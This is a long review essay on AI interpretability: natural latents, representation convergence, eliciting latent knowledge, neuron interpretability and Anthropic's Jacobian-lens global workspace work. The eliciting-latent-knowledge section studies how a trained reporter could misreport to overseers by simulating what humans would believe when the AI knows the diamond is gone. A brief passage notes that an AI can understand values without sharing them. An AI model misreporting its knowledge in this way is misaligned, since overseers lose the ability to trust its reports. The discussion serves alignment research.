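Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out which concepts are certain to have a translation. A latent is a variable that a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of a gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
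- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Measuring either region gives nearly the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can't use the detailed motion in one region to predict the motion in the other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could, in principle, calculate the value of Alice's.

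To prove this, suppose that Alice's latent is natural. When the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so Alice's latent has just one value for each value of Bob's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

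For example, suppose a coin comes up heads with some unknown probability, called its bias, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. To someone who doesn't know the bias, 620 heads in the first batch suggest about 620 in the second. Someone who already knows that the bias is 60% expects about 600 in the second batch whatever happened in the first, so the bias satisfies mediation.

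It also approximately satisfies redundancy. An estimate of a bias p from n flips has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.016 when p is near one half and n is 1,000. Each batch alone therefore gives the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error), and the two estimates will usually be close.

Bob may never have thought about bias and may instead remember the whole first batch, flip by flip. Alice could still estimate the bias by counting the heads. But suppose Alice's concept were the bias combined with the result of the 17th flip in the first batch. This also makes the batches independent, but the second batch gives no information about that flip. If Bob thinks only about the bias, he has nothing that corresponds to Alice's concept.

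Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove that small failures of the conditions lead to small errors in translation. In their version of the example, the concept is which side came up more often in a batch, and all biases are equally likely beforehand. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 3 percentage points of 50%. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side comes up more often.

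A translation that is guaranteed to exist may still be long. In Wentworth's extreme example, an AI represents the world as quantum fields. Its latents would determine the temperature of a gas, but people might never find the formula for calculating it from them. Wentworth and Lorell expect that real minds will often represent natural latents directly. A natural latent is the smallest summary that connects the two parts, which helps a mind with limited capacity, and a mind can recover it even if some observations are missing. They present this as an intuition and don't prove it.

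The theorem also does not show that the things people care about have natural latents. A critic of the 2025 update complained that the theory explains too much at once, because it treats a particular object the same way as a category like "tree". Wentworth regards natural latents as a first step. He thinks they reveal a lot about what information a mind needs to pass around, but much less about the form that information will take.

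### Evidence from trained networks

The best-known evidence that networks converge is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the reasoning is that pictures and texts are partial observations of the same reality, and better models represent that reality more accurately.

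Two networks may have no matching units, so Huh and colleagues compared which things each network represents as similar. They gave pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures with the closest activations in the vision model, then found the 10 captions closest to its caption in the language model. The score was the fraction of the 10 that matched, so 3 matches gave a score of 0.3.

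With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on average. Better language models scored higher, but Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16, out of a possible 1, meant strong or weak alignment. That score is about 16 times the chance level, but more than eight in ten of the neighbours still differ between the networks.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the activations at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these measures can give high scores to networks with nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values a network uses for each item. Chance similarity grows with the ratio of width to the number of items, which was as high as 8 in some comparisons. Depth also matters, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other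 and report the best match. The number of layer pairs that could match by chance rises from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data so that the captions no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. If s is the original score and τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles beat, the corrected score is

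(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured the correlation between each pair's similarity and the language model's capability. The correction lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of the whole arrangement, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours. So more capable models are more alike in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in the distances between items or the overall arrangement. Gröger and colleagues treat this finding as a weaker version of the original hypothesis, which they name after Aristotle, Plato's student. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the link between performance and similarity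 holds only for shared neighbours.

People also disagree about what the networks are converging to. Huh and colleagues' answer involves how often events a and b occur together compared with chance:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of hours, and both occur in 0.8%, they coincide 80 times as often as they would by chance. A network that learned such ratios would place thunder near lightning, whether it learned from sounds or text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, in which the underlying reality is a probability distribution over events. It argues that representations can't converge to this distribution because it isn't a representation. The objection is partly about wording, since networks could still converge to an accurate representation of the distribution.

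A more practical doubt is that the networks may form similar concepts because they have so much else in common. People took the photographs they learn from, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares the similarity to convergent evolution, which gave sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs similar shapes because they faced similar pressures. On this account, convergence is real and useful, but a change of architecture or training could end it. Models that learn more from their own trial and error and less from human data might share fewer of our concepts.

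Human data can't be the whole explanation, though. *Natural Abstractions* mentions that researchers found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. But the review also describes networks that learned different representations of the same mathematical problem, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order. The evidence supports substantial overlap for familiar things but falls well short of showing identical concepts. Even a perfect score for shared neighbours wouldn't be enough for retargeting, because two networks can both represent poodles as similar to beagles without either having a separate concept of a dog that someone could write into a planner.

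### Concepts that may not carry over

A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update argued that some concepts, such as love, humour and probably consciousness, are natural for people but less so for AI systems. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about reflective concepts.

Bushnaq's reply to Yudkowsky applies here too, since a mind that found nothing funny might still need the concept of humour to predict people. Natural latents give this reply some support, because people leave traces of their sense of humour throughout their writing and behaviour, and either half of the world's jokes would reveal roughly the same sense of humour. The objection also overstates Wentworth's original claim, which was that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural concepts. That could be true even if human values are not natural concepts.

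The same reader raised a harder objection, that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that also depend on the human mind. An AI with an excellent concept of what people value now might extend it to new situations in its own way. The reader concluded that people would have to aim the AI at what they would value after much more learning and reflection. An AI is unlikely to pick up that concept by itself, and nobody knows how to point a planner at it. The reply about jokes doesn't answer this objection, because there are no records of reflection that hasn't happened yet.

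Concepts could also become alien as AI systems become more capable than people. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that this depends on the kind of concept. Weak image classifiers recognise dogs by confused patterns, and better ones use features closer to those people use. There may be no better way to pick out dogs, so a superhuman system would probably keep something like our concept. People's concept of a dog has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, but they have replaced their theories of fundamental physics, and a superhuman system would probably go on replacing them. It would also invent concepts for its own purposes, as the inventors of chess did with the pawn.

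If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, people could learn many of these new concepts, just as someone can learn about snow. *Natural Abstractions* makes an exception for concepts too complex for a human brain. Such concepts would be a bigger problem for reading an AI's plans than for choosing its goal, since people can try to build the goal out of concepts they already understand.

An AI system can share people's concepts without sharing their values, just as a swindler needs to understand trust well in order to abuse it. In his 2023 plan, Wentworth expected networks to have the concepts, but he gave only about a 10% chance that rewarding them in the obvious ways, and fixing problems as they came up, would get them to pursue what people want.

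### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Even if an AI shares our concepts, we might be unable to find out what it believes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the cameras, the AI may know that the diamond is gone, but people watching the video will think it is safe. They would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on what it knows.

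They could train a reporter, an extra component that reads the AI's activations and answers questions. They would train it on cases where they were confident of the answer, but two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator finds what the AI represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as the answer. Their answers differ only when people judge wrongly, which is when people most need the reporter.

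Training might even favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 of them wrong. A perfect simulator would match every label, so it would score higher than a perfect translator, whose answers would differ from the 50 wrong labels. More careful labelling could remove the mistakes, but then both reporters would get a perfect score, so training still wouldn't favour the translator.

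Christiano and colleagues considered favouring simpler reporters as one remedy. This helps only if translating the AI's knowledge is simpler than simulating a person, so it depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the AI has a concept close to "diamond", the translator only has to find it. If the AI's concepts are alien, the translation may be so long that a model of a human observer is simpler, and the remedy would select the wrong reporter. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also raises the possibility that a good translator later stops working because the AI suddenly develops new concepts that the translator can't handle.

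### Fixing exactly what a concept refers to

Writing a goal into an AI raises a related problem. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that appears whenever the system works out what a user intends. The pattern might stand for what the user intends, what the user literally asked for, or what would win the user's approval. These usually coincide, but a powerful planner could bring about very different outcomes depending on which one it pursued.

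Suppose someone has the same thought on seeing a horse and on seeing a cow on a dark night. Philosophers call the question of why the thought is about horses, and not about things that are either horses or cows in the dark, the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation can't answer such questions, including the methods researchers used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

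Experiments can narrow down the possible meanings. For example, putting the red-door agent in a maze with blue doors shows what it is heading for. If there are 1,000 possible meanings and each experiment rules out half of those left, ten experiments are enough. But this works only for meanings that people have thought of, and only if they can tell which result is the right one, which they can't do in cases like the stolen diamond.

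If natural abstractions are as discrete as the hypothesis requires, a rough indication would be enough to pick out the intended concept, because no other natural concept would be close to it. *Natural Abstractions* mentions the writer Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be too many very similar abstractions. Retargeting could then fail even in an AI that had all our concepts, because people might choose a similar concept instead of the one they wanted.

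A concept can also split as an AI learns more. Physicists had a single concept of mass until relativity showed that it could mean either rest mass, which doesn't depend on speed, or relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The two differ by about five parts in a billion at the Earth's speed around the Sun, but at 90% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 2.3 times rest mass. Someone who wrote down a goal about mass in 1800 couldn't have said which they meant, because nothing in their experience distinguished the two.

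Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers cases where the old theory made correct predictions, but the difficult cases here are the ones where it didn't. An AI might one day split the concept of a person in a similar way, or decide that the category is an illusion. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers preventing this by fixing an AI's concepts in place, but suggests that an AI that can't form new concepts might also be unable to learn much.

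## Whether individual neurons can be understood

Even if an AI system shares people's concepts, researchers have to find where it represents them. Single neurons are an obvious place to look, because each one has its own activation and always adds the same vector to the residual stream. In 2026 several groups reported that most neurons can be understood, though for several years most researchers had thought this was hopeless.

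### Neurons with unrelated triggers

Early studies of image networks found many neurons that matched recognisable things, and some that didn't. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons with unrelated triggers polysemantic. Neurons in language models looked harder to understand. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated sequences of words. The median neuron in a small Anthropic test model scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14 for how well a person could make sense of it, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

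Superposition seemed to explain this. If a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it can represent each concept with a combination of neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how two neurons could represent five concepts. The two activations are the coordinates of a point, and each concept has a direction, with the five directions spaced 72° apart. A later layer can score each concept as a probe does, by taking the dot product of the point and the concept's direction. If only "dog" is active, it scores 1, its two neighbours score cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two score cos 144° ≈ −0.81. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore picks out only "dog", even though neither neuron represents a concept by itself.

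The scheme fails when two concepts that aren't neighbours are active together. Each scores only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the concept between them scores 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the later layer misses both and detects the absent one between them. Packing therefore works only for concepts that rarely appear together. If each of the five appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more will appear together in about one text in 1,000. Anthropic's researchers trained a tiny network to store 400 features in 30 neurons, and it packed them this way when the features were rare enough.

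Superposition meant that individual neurons would be hard to interpret. Many different ways of packing concepts into neurons would work almost equally well, so the choice of which concepts shared a neuron would be largely arbitrary. Researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network.

### Separating the mixture

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to do this. It takes the activations x of one layer and computes

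f = g(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vf + b

Each number in f, called a latent, is a candidate concept, and the matching column of V is its direction. The function g keeps the few largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, V and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used 64 latents for every number in x and let only 32 be nonzero at a time. If x has 1,000 numbers, there are 64,000 latents, and 99.95% of them are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that allowing so few nonzero latents at once will make the autoencoder give each one a single meaning.

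Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported good results from this method on the small model whose neurons had looked meaningless. The company said at the time that the main obstacle to interpreting large language models was now engineering rather than science.

Later results were worse. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from DeepMind's team, describes practical tasks on which simpler methods often beat autoencoders. An autoencoder reproduces the original activations imperfectly, leaving a remainder that nobody can interpret. It can also split one concept across several latents, and a latent for a general concept can fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead.

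Heap and colleagues found a problem with the evidence that latents are meaningful. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations. To score a latent, they had a language model write an explanation of it from texts that activated it. They then gave a model the explanation and texts with certain words marked, and had it judge whether the latent had activated on those words. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones.

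Latents from a random network can score well because the network still processes a given word in much the same way each time. A latent can therefore respond to "Tuesday" and get an explanation that is easy to confirm. In trained models, but not in random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. Autoencoders probably find concepts that a model has learned, but a high score is poor evidence that they have.

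### The return to neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers were wrong to compare autoencoders with the output of the feed-forward part, which sums the vectors of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves and needed about 100 times fewer units to account for the same behaviour.

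Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the plural "managers" is closer. The researchers estimated each neuron's influence on this preference, kept the most influential ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the right verb and the wrong one. They then calculated

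faithfulness = (m with the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m with all − m with none)

which is 1 if the chosen neurons preserve the whole preference. Of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought faithfulness close to 1. That is as few as with autoencoder features, and nobody had to train an autoencoder.

They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. So the model appears to identify Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

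In his October essay, Nick Cammarata makes the much broader claim that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition, which he helped produce. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of an MIT Technology Review article, he now says the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron had a single trigger, which researchers missed because they were looking for objects.

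Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last-layer neurons had been interpretable. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, he found that 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room causes superposition, neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. This is the best evidence in the essay because it differs from what we would expect under superposition, but it comes from one family of image networks and relies on Cammarata's judgement of what is interpretable.

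He explains most of the remaining puzzles by saying that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that its triggers were unrelated.

In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied a different model with weaker tools. The new figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone stricter could count those as separate jobs.

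Cammarata and four colleagues at the company Goodfire tested the claim more formally in November. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In these models, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by just 2.9%.

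A small rise in loss doesn't rule out serious damage to some rare ability, because loss is an average. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For a model with a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. That rise could mean that every correct token became about 6% less likely, or that 99% of them were unaffected and the other 1% became about 330 times less likely.

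A language model could also use a neuron's description to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This is easier than it sounds because the alternatives were random texts. For example, describing a Colorado neuron as "American states" would be enough to pass, since most random passages don't mention any state. A stricter test used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

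Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by a different method. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John", but an automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

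A neuron always adds the same vector, so it can have many triggers but only one effect. Shone and Dunlap also examined facts, which seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable.

These findings are compatible with superposition elsewhere in a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 460,000 neurons write to a residual stream that has only 4,096 numbers per token, so their vectors must overlap. But the findings are evidence against the claim that the neurons themselves are too mixed to understand. Goodfire, Anthropic and Arora's group used different methods and mostly different models, which makes their agreement fairly persuasive.

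### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's 2.9% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high. The same rise appears in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron in a layer for every token:

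| Family | Weights | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The post also shows that Goodfire's model looks less sparse when the count includes a shared expert that processes every token, which Goodfire left alone. Goodfire's rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons, up from 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the share fell to 12%.

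Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router, because a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not apply to it.

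These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons serve a single purpose. A larger model stores more information about any given subject and might use more single-purpose neurons for it. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly. The group's results so far matter more for reading a whole step of a model's thinking, because that step involves more neurons as models grow.

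### From neurons to a computation

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly doubt how much follows from it. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, and Jacob Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata says some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

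Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's estimate that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A neuron's label describes when it fires and what it adds, but not why thousands of neurons together produced a particular answer. A similar gap appears in arithmetic when we repeatedly halve a whole number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 26, we reach 1 in 10 steps and never go above 40, while starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rules take only seconds to understand, but knowing them doesn't give us a short explanation of this difference.

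A model that reasons at length is much harder to follow. If it needs 286,000 neurons for each token and writes 10,000 tokens before it acts, an investigator must account for nearly three billion activations. Even for the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues had to choose 23 of 257 neurons by hand. They say that a reasonably complete circuit (the set of connected parts behind a behaviour) is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group neurons. Neuron labels also leave out everything that attention does.

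It isn't obvious how to group neurons into circuits. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous CarolusRenniusVitellius, argues that the field lacks a clear account of what counts as a computation in a neural network. Without one, two researchers could draw the boundaries of a circuit differently and have no way to settle which was right.

Some concepts may be represented only by combinations of neurons. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a network that tracks the position of a simulated car. When researchers moved the network's activations in a straight line from one position to another, the output was garbled at some points along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. This would happen if the activations for different positions lay along a curve. On a circle, for instance, the straight line between two opposite points runs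 through the centre, which isn't on the circle and so represents no position. Labels for single neurons wouldn't reveal such a curve.

Another commentator, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that this research was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Descriptions based on ordinary text may be least reliable for such behaviour. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that usually concerns Colorado but in rare cases concerns tornadoes, so a label that is nearly always right can still miss something. The commentator also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for their unpublished architectures.

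### What readable neurons would change

Many of these neurons respond to ordinary things, which is the most awkward finding for Yudkowsky's view. A network with neurons for Colorado, the *Titanic* and the name John does not look like a mind whose contents have no good translation. But these examples are all things in the outside world, and Yudkowsky expects the large differences to be in reflective concepts. The unexplained 2–4% of neurons might be noise or might represent the untranslatable concepts, so it would be useful to know what they do.

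If most neurons have a single function, Wentworth's complaint that researchers choose the wrong units is somewhat weaker. His plan still needs much more, because a single neuron is unlikely to represent "what the user intends", and a complete list of neuron labels wouldn't identify a planner or the place where it gets its goal.

Whether individual neurons can be understood has little bearing on Shah's doubts. A network could be readable neuron by neuron and still contain no goal that anyone could replace, as is the case with the table on the five-by-five grid.

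Studying individual neurons most benefits researchers who aim to read a model only partially. They can examine the neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder that might distort what the model computes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful for problems that nobody has collected examples of yet.

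## Whether a model's unspoken thoughts can be read

A useful reading of a model's thoughts would have to be much shorter than a list of neuron labels. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described a method that turns any activation in the residual stream into a ranked list of words. In their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they also argue that these words come from a small, privileged part of the model's activity, which the model uses for deliberate reasoning.

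The term "global workspace" in their title comes from neuroscience. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists largely of specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. One recognises faces, for example, and another keeps the body upright. In his theory, a small amount of information at any moment enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can talk about this information, hold it in mind and use it in an unfamiliar task, while the brain's other processing runs automatically. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same functions in language models. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

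### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put into words what they are consciously thinking about, so the researchers looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They did this with the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to study neurons.

To build the lens, the researchers run a text through the model and pick a layer ℓ and a token position t. A tiny change to one number in the residual stream there alters the numbers that come out of the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in final number i for each unit of change in number j. The researchers average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix per layer:

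J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where t′ is either t or a later position. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix, which stands in for all the remaining layers. They then apply the steps that the model itself uses to turn a final activation into words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the result, W_U gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest numbers are the readout.

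Averaging over texts separates what a thought is about from how the model uses it in a particular text. In a text that asks how many legs a spider has, a slight push towards the concept of a spider makes the model more likely to say "eight". Suppose the push raises the score of "eight" by 4 in texts like this one, which make up one in a thousand, and has no effect on it elsewhere. Suppose it also raises the score of "spider" by 1 in a fifth of all texts. The average effects are 0.004 on "eight" and 0.2 on "spider", so the lens gives "spider", although the spider question alone would have pointed to "eight". In practice, even 10 texts were enough to beat two older methods, and using more improved the results modestly.

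One of the older methods, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every activation as if it came from the final layer. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones. The other, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's eventual output from each layer, so it tends to skip to the answer. On a question about the colour of Mars that didn't name the planet, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. (The researchers number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

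*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside interpretability researcher, explains why the Jacobian does better here than a learned predictor. The predictor picks up whatever usually follows when a model is thinking about basketball, including the results of later processing. The Jacobian measures the effect of thinking about basketball very slightly more, which is too small a change to set off that processing.

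### The J-space

In each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more of these directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so a weighted sum of enough of them can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding at most k of these directions, each with a nonnegative weight, where k is usually 25 or less.

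In the example of two neurons that represented five concepts, with directions 72° apart, the J-space for k = 1 is five rays from the centre. An activation halfway between two neighbouring rays is 36° from each, so it is outside the J-space. Its J-space component is the nearest point on either ray. This component is cos 36° ≈ 0.81 times as long as the activation and accounts for 0.81², or about 65%, of the activation's squared length.

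Real activations have a much smaller J-space component. The researchers found that about 25 directions are typically active at once, and that they explain at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would. *J-Space* (2026), an independent guide to the work, warns that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

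It also doesn't mean that a model has 25 separate thoughts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, the readouts contained only about six of them at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were in the readouts after the first few, including those it hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category by activating many of its members.

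Readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Between about layers 38 and 92, which the researchers call the workspace layers, they show fairly abstract concepts that often persist from one token to the next. After that, they predict the next token.

### Five properties of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that neuroscientists associate with a workspace. The first is that the model can report the workspace's contents. Their method partly guarantees this, because they chose the directions for their effect on what the model says. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" was in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model said "Rugby".

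In a harder test, the researchers compared the effect of the J-space with that of the rest of the activation. They made a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from just before the model talked about the concept, and split this vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's J-space component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, with a change of the same size, did so in 5% of trials. That rate fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the remainder from re-creating the concept in the J-space.

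The second property is control. The researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the readout. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout contained "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In both cases the model wrote only the sentence about the painting. The model was worse at keeping thoughts out. Calling a concept irrelevant made it appear less often, but when the model was told not to think about a concept, it appeared no less often than when the concept was merely mentioned.

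These instructions changed little outside the J-space. Asking the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python made "python" appear in the readout. But after the researchers removed the J-space component from a probe for Python code, the instruction barely changed the probe's output, while real Python code changed it a lot. The model seems to have represented the idea of Python while still processing the code as JavaScript.

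The third property, internal reasoning, matters most for reading a model's thoughts. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. To complete it, the model has to identify the animal, but it never writes the animal's name. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers. The researchers then measured the amounts of the spider direction, a, and the ant direction, b, in the activation h, and exchanged them:

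new h = h + (b − a) v_spider + (a − b) v_ant

If a is 5 and b is 1, for example, this removes 4 units of "spider", adds 4 units of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers tested the swap on 50 questions of this kind, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. It produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps also affected planning. After a line ending in "night", the model was going to write "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light", it wrote "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

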